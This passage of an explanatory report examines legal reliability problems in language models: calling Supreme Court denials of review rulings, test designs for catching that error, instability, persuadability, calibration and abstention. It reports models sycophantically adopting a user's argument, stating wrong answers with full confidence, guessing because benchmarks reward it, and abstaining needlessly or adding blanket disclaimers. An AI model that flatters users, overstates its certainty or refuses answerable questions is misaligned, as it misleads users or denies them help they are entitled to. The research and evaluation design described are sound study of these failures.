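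SCOTUSblog found some improvement by 2025. In 2023, ChatGPT had said that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, when she had joined the majority, and had described the impeachment of a Justice James F. West, who never existed. The newer models made neither mistake, and kept to the right answer when the tester tried to make them doubt it. But the premise that the Court "upheld" a ruling it declined to review is harder to catch, because the ruling did survive and the Court did act on the case.

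Letting the model search for sources may not help. The order denying a petition names the case and states that the Court denies review, but it doesn't discuss copyright, machines or authors. A search system that looks for text resembling the question will therefore tend to rank articles about *Thaler* far above the order. Many systems also split documents into passages, so a model could receive the end of Bomboy's article, which describes the Court as having "agreed with" the government, without the beginning, which reports that the Court denied the petition without comment. Models usually follow the sources they are given, as Molfetta and colleagues found with altered EU documents.

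Retrieving the order isn't enough, because the order doesn't explain what a denial means. The model has to supply that meaning from its training or from another source.

### Building matched questions

To test whether a model confuses denials with rulings, a researcher can describe the same dispute several times and change only how it ended. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* recommends this kind of pairing. Its main example is a person who lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. They have 60, because a federal agency is a party. The deadline would be 30 days if the opponent were private, so a model that has memorized one deadline will get one version of the question wrong.

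For denials, an invented case works well:

*In 1980, a federal court of appeals held that a Michigan statute against telling fortunes for money violates the First Amendment. Michigan asked the Supreme Court to reverse.*

The researcher then adds one of the four endings in the table and asks two questions. The first is whether the Supreme Court has decided if such a ban is constitutional. The second is which courts must now treat an identical ban as unconstitutional, with a federal trial court in Michigan and one in Oregon as the options.

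| Ending | Has the Supreme Court decided? | Must the Michigan court follow? | Must the Oregon court follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Court denied review. | No | Yes, because of the court of appeals | No |
| An equally divided Court affirmed. | No | Yes, because of the court of appeals | No |
| The Court summarily affirmed. | Yes, on the precise issues presented | Yes | Yes |
| The Court affirmed in a majority opinion. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

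The story is set in 1980 because the Court now rarely uses summary affirmance in cases like this. Before 1988, when a federal court of appeals struck down a state statute on constitutional grounds, the state could appeal as of right or petition for certiorari, so all four endings are possible.

Three of the endings contain the word "affirmed". A model that treats that word as proof of a ruling will do well on denials and fail on cases where the Court is equally divided. The second question catches a different error, in which a model correctly answers that a denial decides nothing but wrongly concludes that no court has to follow the ruling below.

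Invented cases show whether a model understands the outcomes. Testing whether it also remembers them requires real cases, which are harder to match. Merits rulings are usually more famous than denials, so a model could seem to distinguish the two when it merely knows more about famous cases. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the popularity of people, places and other named things by their Wikipedia page views. Across 22 models, page views had an average correlation of 0.70 with how familiar the names were to the model. Most denials don't have their own page, so researchers could instead match cases by the number of news articles about them.

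Real cases should include old and recent ones, because Dahl and colleagues found the most errors in the oldest and newest cases. Items on which the Court acted after a model's training cutoff need a separate score, because the model can only find the outcome by searching. Every question also needs a date, because the correct answer can change. In December 2014 the Court had not decided whether the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but by July 2015 it had. The Court's October 2014 denials of review make good test items because their practical effects, described in Vladeck's *100. Same-Sex Marriage and the 2014 Long Conference*, looked so much like those of a ruling.

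The researcher should ask each question in both neutral and leading wording. For a denial, the leading version is "Why did the Supreme Court uphold this ruling?" For a merits ruling, it is "Since the Supreme Court declined to decide this, can courts in Oregon go their own way?" Using both wordings prevents a model from scoring well by rejecting every premise, as Llama 2 did in the study by Dahl and colleagues.

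Texas cases can test whether a model has simply memorized that a refusal means nothing. A researcher can describe a Texas appeals court opinion and add one of three endings: a civil petition "denied", a civil petition "refused" or a criminal petition "refused". Only the civil refusal gives the opinion more authority. A model that applies the federal rule everywhere will get the civil refusal wrong, while one that has learned that "refused" means approval in Texas will get the criminal refusal wrong. Few users will ask about this, so researchers should score the Texas items separately.

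### Scoring the answers

Over-reading and under-reading need separate rates:

Over-reading rate = denials that the model calls rulings / all denials

Under-reading rate = rulings that the model calls open / all rulings

Suppose a test has 100 denials and 100 merits rulings. A model that reports 12 denials as rulings and 9 rulings as open questions has an over-reading rate of 12% and an under-reading rate of 9%. The table compares it with two models that each give the same answer every time. The last column shows each model's accuracy on a more realistic mixture, with 99 denials for every ruling.

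| Model | Over-reading | Under-reading | Accuracy on this test | Accuracy with 99 denials per ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model in the example | 12% | 9% | 89.5% | 88% |
| Always answers "not decided" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Always answers "decided" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1% |

On the realistic mixture, the model that always answers "not decided" scores higher than the one that can usually tell a denial of review from a ruling. A useless model could therefore score well on a test that reports only a single accuracy figure, or on one that contains only denials.

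If a single score is needed, one option is to subtract both rates from 1. The model in the example scores 1 − 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.79, while any model that ignores the outcome scores about 0. With 100 items of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 7% to 20% for over-reading and about 5% to 16% for under-reading, so this result doesn't show that the model makes one mistake more often than the other.

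The same two rates apply to the question about which courts must follow the ruling. A model over-reads if it includes a court that is free to disagree and under-reads if it leaves out one that must follow. The results should report equally divided courts and summary affirmances separately. They should also report answers such as "I don't know" separately, because a model could otherwise lower both rates by declining to answer.

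People usually ask chatbots for explanations or summaries, and a model that can define a denial of review may still write "upheld" in a summary. The test should therefore include some open requests, such as a paragraph about the case for a newsletter, along with yes-or-no questions, which are easy to grade. Graders of the open answers could reasonably accept phrases like "let stand" unless the answer also suggests that the justices approved of the ruling.

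Using another model as the grader is risky, because a grader that treats a denial as upholding the decision below will mark that error as correct. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* makes a similar point about automated judges and recommends that experts confirm the judges' labels on high-risk claims. It estimates 125 to 250 hours of expert time for 250 prompts with much more detailed records, so 200 items of this kind should take less.

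### Finding out which cause is at work

Further versions of the test can separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in training text | Compare denials that most articles describe correctly with equally famous ones that most articles get wrong | More over-reading in the second group |
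| "Cert. denied" in citations | Cite the same lower-court ruling with and without the phrase, and ask which courts must follow it | The model lists more courts when the phrase is there |
| Misleading headlines | Show the headline alone, then with the accurate article below it | Less over-reading with the article |
| The user's premise | Ask in neutral words, then with "upheld" | More over-reading with "upheld" |
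| Commentary in search results | Supply the Court's order, then an article that misdescribes it | More over-reading with the article |

The first comparison is the weakest, because cases that journalists misreport may also be inherently more confusing. The others hold the case constant, so they can show more clearly what caused a difference in the model's answers.

The results would also suggest different fixes. If a model mistakes a refusal for a ruling only when it has misleading commentary, developers could have the search system attach the Court's order, with a sentence on its legal effect, to every case it retrieves. If the model still makes the mistake when given the order and explanation, developers would have to change how they train or instruct it.

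## How models overstate settled doctrine

A model overstates the law when it presents one side of an unresolved legal dispute as settled law, even if courts later adopt that side. In early 2024, for example, a chatbot could have told a worker in New York that Title VII requires no more evidence from majority-group plaintiffs than from anyone else. The Supreme Court unanimously adopted that view in *Ames* the following year, but the answer would still have been an overstatement because the question was open in New York at the time. By contrast, Lexis+ AI was wrong about settled law when it applied the *Casey* test, which had been overruled.

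The eventual outcome of a case can't show whether an earlier answer overstated the law. A grader has to check whether informed lawyers disagreed when the answer was given, and whether the answer mentioned the disagreement. Most of the evidence is less direct and comes from researchers who ask models to pick a winner on questions that divided judges or ordinary readers, then look at how easily the pick changes.

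### Answers that change on repetition

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 federal appeals that judges had decided 2–1. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarize each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments, and change the names to make the cases harder to recognize. They then asked three models 20 times, in identical words, which party should win each case. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. They counted a model as unstable on a case if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party.

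| Model | Questions | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | 500 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 500 | 50.4% |
| o1 | 50 | 28% |

The figure for o1 is less certain because of the small sample, and OpenAI fixed that model's temperature at 1, which adds randomness. All four figures are minimums, because a model that favors the other party one time in 20 would still have a 36% chance of giving 20 matching answers.

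A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers reached opposite conclusions because they weighted the arguments differently. One case about commercial speech depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. Each of the three main models upheld the restriction in some runs and rejected it in others.

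When a model changes its answer to a repeated legal question, it has overstated its certainty, because each answer reads like a reasoned conclusion. Suppose 14 of a model's 20 answers favor one party. A user who asks once has a 30% chance of getting the minority answer, and nothing in the answer indicates that the model usually concludes the opposite.

When a model's answers change as a question is repeated, that is only weak evidence that the law is unsettled. If unsettled law were the main cause, different models should be unstable on the same questions. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, when chance alone would produce about 12, so most of the instability was particular to one model. Stable answers are even weaker evidence that the law is settled. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 89% of these questions, although all of them had divided the judges, and it agreed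 with the court only 53% of the time.

The prompt also required the model to pick a winner. A judge has to pick one too, so the choice is an overstatement only if someone presents it as settled law.

### Answers that follow the advocate

Newer models are more consistent when they are simply asked the same question again. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 on 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Given only the facts and the legal issue, the models gave their own most common answer 89% to 97% of the time.

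The main experiment added arguments. Four models acted as Advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them. Twenty Judges, which were models at various settings, then read the facts with one argument for each party and chose a winner. The two arguments always came from different Advocates, assigned to the parties at random, so each Advocate should have won about half the time if its skill made no difference. For each pair of Advocates, the researchers calculated:

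Pairwise persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of Advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one Advocate always won.

Every Judge could be persuaded to some degree. Averaged over all pairs, the more successful Advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the Judge. In each Judge's most lopsided pairing, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

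Some of this is desirable, since a judge should respond to good arguments, but the order of the arguments should not matter. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order reversed. The winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the Judge, 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1, 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58% with GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5-nano had seemed the hardest Judge to persuade, but it had probably been choosing partly at random, which also gives each Advocate about half the wins.

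The researchers asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the Judges did. The Judges rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest, but neither graduate did. The Judges may respond to features that lawyers don't value. However, the graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, and guessing would produce about 90 agreements, so their ratings are a poor standard of comparison.

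Another experiment was closer to an ordinary chatbot conversation. A model first decided a case without arguments, then was given GPT-5.1's argument for the other side. With the larger of two reasoning budgets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when the prompt contained only the argument, and in 55% when the prompt also included its first answer and presented the argument as the user's reply. GPT-5.1 at medium effort changed its answer less often in the second setup, in 11% of trials compared with 17%. Suttle and Lillis connect Claude's pattern to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. When a model has this tendency, its agreement with a user's argument is weak evidence of what the law is.

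### Answers that depend on the wording

Many disputes depend on what an ordinary word covers. Suppose a driver's policy covers "accessories" in the car, and an accident damages a GPS device. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios like this, each in nine wordings. Depending on the wording, the model had to say whether the driver was covered, whether he was not covered, or whether it agreed or disagreed with a statement.

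All nine wordings produced the same result in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. That figure understates the consistency of the better models. The 15 models tested included GPT-2, from 2019, and no reasoning models. On the plain yes-or-no wording, six of them gave the same answer to at least 127 scenarios, whatever the facts. GPT-4 was fully consistent on only five scenarios, but at least seven of the nine wordings produced the same result on 125. Four wordings, three of which used "not" or "disagree", produced about two thirds of the answers that differed from the majority, so some of the inconsistency reflects trouble with negation. Still, a lawyer who wants a particular answer could reword the question until a model gives it, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

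They also compared the models with about 30 people per scenario. GPT-4 came closest when given the plain wording, and its probabilities predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Even a correct prediction can overstate agreement about ordinary meaning, because a bare "yes" doesn't show that 14 of 30 readers would have answered "no".

Arbel and Hoffman (2026) argue in *Generative Gap Filling* that lawyers overestimate how often a contract really leaves a question open. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate of guessing, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models were right 88% of the time, and different models kept giving the same answer under different prompts. If Arbel and Hoffman are right, a firm answer about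 a missing term may be justified more often than critics assume.

Their design works because the researchers could check the models' answers against hidden text that the parties had written. A circuit split has no such text. The models were also right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen an unusual term, so answering as firmly on unusual deals as on usual ones would overstate how reliable the answers on unusual deals are. Arbel and Hoffman exclude from their argument gaps that the parties left open because they disagreed.

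### When a model never departs from the rule

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges, and the two then-current reasoning models it tested gave perfectly consistent answers. In the experiment, the judge has to decide which state's law applies after a driver has an accident that severely injures his passenger. Her pain, disfigurement and similar losses come to $750,000. Nebraska would let her recover all of it, while Kansas, as its law stood when the judges took part, capped such damages at $250,000.

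The accident happens in one of those states, and both people live in the other. Half the participants sat as judges in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The rest sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which person was more sympathetic.

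GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached the result that the experiment counted as correct in all 200 runs. The human judges did so 52% of the time. Other models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state every time, which was right in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming.

Posner and Saran offer several explanations for the judges' results:

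- **Discretion.** South Dakota's test may allow more than one answer, in which case some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate choices.
- **Mistakes.** Some judges may have misread the facts, most commonly about where the passenger lived.
- **Justice.** Judges may have disliked a cap that denied a badly injured person most of her damages. Only 31% of them applied Kansas law, when the experiment's answer key called for 46%. They avoided the cap more often under South Dakota's flexible test than under Wyoming's rule. Sympathy for a particular party made no significant difference.

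In Wyoming, where the rule is clear, GPT-5 followed the law even when the result was harsh. South Dakota is harder to classify because Posner and Saran doubt that its test has only one answer. The legal commentary behind the test describes a shared home state only as "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and one of the judges gave a reasoned argument for the place of the accident. If Posner and Saran are right, GPT-5 took the same side of an arguable question 100 times out of 100, and repeating the question would never have revealed the other side.

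This still doesn't prove that GPT-5 overstated the law. It was prompted to act as a judge, and a judge's opinion is supposed to end in a decision. In one South Dakota run, GPT-5 dismissed the case cited against its conclusion as "distinguishable and not controlling", as a human judge might. The same paragraph would be an overstatement if a client had asked how safe the conclusion was, but the experiment didn't include that question for any model.

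### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give a name to what happens when a model meets a term with several legitimate meanings and settles on one, bypassing the debate through which people normally work out such meanings. They accept that models often have to choose a meaning to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of nine harms:

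| Level | Harm | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop working through the competing meanings themselves |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | People lose the skills that this work develops |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | Power to fix meanings moves from publicly accountable people to those who design and deploy models |
| Output | Epistemic narrowing | The user doesn't see other reasonable meanings, or that a case is borderline |
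| Output | Normative smuggling | The model's value judgment replaces the user's and looks neutral |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | An early answer becomes the default because others reuse it |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Different models settle on the same meaning |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups use one word in different senses, or lose a vagueness that helped them cooperate |
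| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become less able to live with open questions |

One legal example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. A contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline, and his insurance covered "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. The answer was that installing such a trampoline can be part of landscaping, but other prompts produced the opposite answer.

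Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to using chatbots to find a word's ordinary meaning because this assumes there is one correct meaning to find, whereas most critics object that chatbots are unreliable. "Landscaping" can mean changing how land looks, maintaining its natural features or altering the environment more broadly. A judge would normally compare these meanings, consider their consequences and defend a choice in public. When a chatbot is asked whether something counts as landscaping and answers only "yes", it leaves out the rival meanings (epistemic narrowing), presents a choice as a fact (normative smuggling) and skips the reasoning that makes a judge's choice legitimate.

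*Snell* is a mild case, because Newsom described his use of the chatbot in a separate opinion, which binds nobody and which critics could answer. An insurance company that rejected claims with the same prompt and didn't disclose it would displace judges' authority more seriously. Gur-Arieh and colleagues collect examples of these harms but don't measure how common they are. They also describe how one company uses unstable answers when moderating online content. It applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case, and if the verdicts differ, it treats the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy.

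A related mistake is presenting one country's law as the law everywhere. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026), seven models responded to 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as unemployment insurance. When instructed to give a single answer, the models used US law in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and China's law in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, they often compared countries or stayed general when responding to English prompts. The prompts were bare noun phrases, and real users give more clues about where they live. But the comparison shows that a developer's instructions can turn a cautious answer into an overstatement.

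### A confident tone on wrong answers

Language models can give wrong legal answers without expressing doubt, so a reader may not be able to detect the errors by tone. In March 2026, the legal research company Descrybe (2026) published a comparison of its own product, DescrybeLM, with ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 practice questions for the bar exam. Descrybe reported that its product answered all 200 correctly, while the three general-purpose models gave 52 wrong answers in total, 49 of them with no sign of doubt.

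Descrybe's team ran the whole study. As LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) reports, GPT-5.2 graded the answers, each model answered each question once, and the company could not rule out that the questions had appeared in the training text of the models, including its own product. These problems make the perfect score hard to interpret, but they matter less for the finding about tone, which other evidence supports. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) had models rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. The averages ranged from 8.8 for Perplexity AI to 9.4 for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, even though the models became less accurate on modern statutory cases.

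Of the 52 wrong answers, 49 expressed no doubt. Whether tone is useful as a warning also depends on how many of the 548 correct answers expressed no doubt, which neither Descrybe's announcement nor LawNext reports. If nearly all of them did, a confident tone wouldn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The grader had a separate label for overconfidence and applied it to only one of the 52 wrong answers, so "confidently wrong" here means only that a wrong answer expressed no doubt.

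Descrybe's data are more encouraging than its conclusion that checking one general-purpose model against another is not a reliable safeguard. Of the 40 questions that at least one of the three models missed, all three missed only one. Comparing the three models' answers would therefore have revealed a disagreement on the other 39, though not which answer was right.

Bar exam questions have official answers, so these were errors about settled law, not overstatements of how settled the law is. They matter because a model that sounds as sure when it is wrong as when it is right gives users no reason to expect it to sound less sure when the law is unsettled.

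### Needless caution

Models also make the opposite mistake by refusing to answer or treating settled law as open. For example, Lexis+ AI reported that the Eleventh Circuit had not ruled on a standard that the court had in fact set.

In October 2026, Demir measured how often models pick a holding when none of the options is correct, and how often they answer "none of these" when one is. His test had 1,670 questions without a correct holding and 3,644 with one. He tested generative models and "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, a decision model, was the most cautious model overall. It picked a holding in 30% of the questions without a correct one, but it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions with one. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious generative model, picked a holding in 38% of the questions without a correct one. All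 the generative models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, answered "none of these" in less than 8% of the questions with a correct holding.

Compared with Gemini, Jev avoided about 130 wrong picks but added more than 660 needless abstentions, or over five for each wrong pick avoided. A lawyer may gladly accept that tradeoff, because an extra lookup takes a few minutes and a false citation can end up in a court filing. For someone without a lawyer or legal database, a needless abstention may mean getting no answer.

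Afane and colleagues found with GPT 5.2 that instructions to be careful can have the same drawback. But deferring isn't always a failure. They describe a claims processor in California who told a researcher that he kept passing questions to senior colleagues because he had worked there for only 17 years.

Blanket disclaimers are a milder form of needless caution. "Laws vary, so consult a lawyer" is usually true, but if a chatbot adds it to every answer, it can't help a user tell an open question from a settled one. A disclaimer also doesn't correct an overstatement. A chatbot that writes "The Supreme Court upheld the human-authorship rule in 2026. This is not legal advice" has still reported a denial of review as a ruling, and the user can't tell from the disclaimer which part to check.

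## Measuring confidence when the law has no agreed answer

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call a model calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right, so a calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

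To check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, researchers need a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. They can get both for settled law, but for an open question they can get only the score, because there is no agreed answer to compare the model's answer with.

### Two formulas and a small case

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins by confidence. It compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin and weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin, n:

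ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a chatbot answers ten legal questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets six right. All ten answers fall into one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. If the chatbot also answers 30 other questions with 60% confidence and gets 18 right, the second bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the overall ECE falls to 0.075. The ten overconfident answers are as misleading as before, but averaging them with the other 30 makes the problem harder to see.

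The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × sum of (p − y)²

In the ten-question case, each right answer has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one has 0.9² = 0.81, and the score is their average, 0.33. Using 60% confidence throughout would have given a better (lower) score of 0.24. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

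ECE lacks that property. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore often report a third measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that always gives the same confidence score has an AUROC of 0.5.

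Models tend to be too confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models current in 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from the law school admission test, and underconfident on easy science questions. Dahl and colleagues had also found overconfidence in older models answering questions about case law. If the pattern holds for legal advice, models will be most overconfident on difficult questions, where users most need a warning.

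Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Probabilities of words

The most direct source of a confidence score is the probability the model calculates for each fragment of text it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but companies often withhold them for commercial models.

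The result is the probability of a particular wording. Suppose a model gives 45% to "Yes", 30% to "The question is open" and 25% to "No court has settled this". "Yes" is the most probable single answer, but the other two both mean that the question is open, and together they have 55%.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proposes deciding in advance which phrases mean the same thing and adding up their probabilities. In his medical example, the model assigns 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, and 20% and 40% under a reworded prompt. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for urgent care stays at 60%. The method then adjusts this total, using cases where the correct probability is known, to estimate the probability that the patient needs urgent care. In the example, the 60% becomes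 51%.

Dixon tested the method partly on simulations, where the final adjustment can be made against exact probabilities. Nobody has exact probabilities for open legal questions, so a lawyer could group the phrases but not make that adjustment.

### Numbers and hedges

A user can also ask any chatbot how confident it is. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested this on 60 cases about Indian contract law and counted how many verdicts were wrong despite a stated confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10.

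| System | Wrong verdicts, of 60 | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity AI | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

Every one of Meta AI's errors came with near-maximum confidence, so its number gave users no warning at all.

One of the 60 cases concerned a point that the researchers considered unsettled. In 2018, India changed its law on when courts must order people to perform their contracts. The Supreme Court of India ruled in 2022 that the change did not apply to earlier contracts, but recalled that ruling in late 2024. Meta AI treated the point as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it told the systems to act as a senior judge and give a "definitive verdict".

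A single confidence score is also ambiguous when the law is unsettled. A model could assign a 95% probability that no court has settled a question, 70% that one side has the better argument, and 60% that this side will win. The answer to "How confident are you?" could be any of the three.

In ordinary conversation, people express doubt with words such as "likely". A researcher can measure how often a model is right when it says "likely" by collecting every answer that contains the word and counting the correct ones. If 55% are correct, readers can take the model's "likely" to mean a 55% chance of being right.

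In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) extended this to hedges of all kinds. They had people rate, from 0 to 100, how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small program to predict the ratings. They could then compare how confident a model's answers sound with how often those answers are right.

Such a program could easily misinterpret legal writing. "The government is likely to succeed" may report a court's finding in an interim order, and a model can be certain that the court made that finding. The word "likely" then expresses the court's doubt about the outcome, not the model's.

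### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling looks for doubt in the variation between answers:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with a setting that lets its answers vary.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, whatever their wording.
3. Calculate how spread out the groups are.

The usual measure of spread is semantic entropy. If p is the share of answers in each group, then:

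Semantic entropy = −sum of (p × log₂ p)

If all 20 answers agree, the entropy is 0. If 14 favor one party and 6 favor the other, it is 0.88. An even split gives 1, the maximum for two groups.

This method works without access to the model's internal probabilities, but it takes many times as much computation as a single answer. Like Dahl and colleagues' check for contradictions, it also misses mistakes that the model makes every time. Claude 3.5's entropy would be zero on most of the split appeals in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study. The grouping step is also risky in law, because software might put "the Supreme Court let the ruling stand" and "the Supreme Court upheld the ruling" in the same group, which would hide the difference between a denial of review and a decision.

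Tao and colleagues compared these methods on short factual questions. The table gives their results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025 whose fragment probabilities are available. SimpleQA is the harder of the two question sets.

| Source of the confidence score | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, NQ-Open | AUROC, NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges, ordinary prompt | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
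| Hedges, when told to hedge if unsure | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| A stated number | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Fragment probabilities | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Repeated sampling, grouped by meaning | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Repeated sampling had the lowest calibration error on both sets, but an error of 0.34 is still larger than the gap in the ten-question case. On the hard questions, the model's unprompted hedges separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. GPT-5-mini's hedges did much better on those questions (AUROC 0.76), so a method that works for one model may fail for another. These were trivia questions, and the figures may not carry over to law.

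### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers and controls how often the set includes the right one. A simple version, with invented numbers, works like this:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers, and record the probability that the model gave to the right answer each time.
2. To include the right answer at least 90% of the time, find the tenth-lowest of those probabilities. Suppose it is 15%.
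3. For a new question, keep every answer to which the model gives 15% or more.

If the model gives 55% to "covered", 35% to "not covered" and 10% to "covered in part", the user gets the first two answers. The 90% guarantee holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones.

Legal questions may not meet that condition, because a new statute or an overruling can make the old questions a poor guide to new ones. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 85 of every 100 questions concern stable law and 15 concern recent changes, the sets could include the right answer for 98% of the stable questions and only 45% of the others, and still reach 90% overall. Open questions can't be among the first 99, since nobody knows their answers. A set with two answers shows only that the model could not exclude either, which may be because it lacks relevant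 information.

All of these methods share that last weakness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that standard calibration measures don't distinguish doubt that comes from the question from doubt that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A user therefore can't tell from a low confidence score whether the law is unsettled, a fact is missing or the model needs to do more research.

### Why models guess

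A model can decline to give a doubtful answer instead of attaching a probability to it. Developers can train models to do this, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

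The paper examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave it partial credit at best. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four other popular benchmarks did not reward abstaining either.

The proposed remedy is to set a confidence threshold, t, and tell the model about it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect this score if it answers:

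p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 points at 90%. A model that is 80% sure should answer at the 75% threshold, where its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. It should abstain at the 90% threshold, where its expected score is −1.

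This argument proves that guessing maximizes the score. It doesn't show how much benchmark scores shape models, but a training experiment supports the idea. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that rewarding models only for right answers often makes their calibration worse. The researchers had the model state its confidence in each answer and combined the usual reward with a Brier score, so that a wrong answer at 90% confidence was penalized far more than one at 20%. This improved both calibration and accuracy.

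Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalized may not change what it does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) increased the penalty and found that models still failed to abstain when they should have. Their stated confidence was about as informative as before, but they didn't act on it. A developer could instead have separate software withhold any answer whose confidence is below a set threshold.

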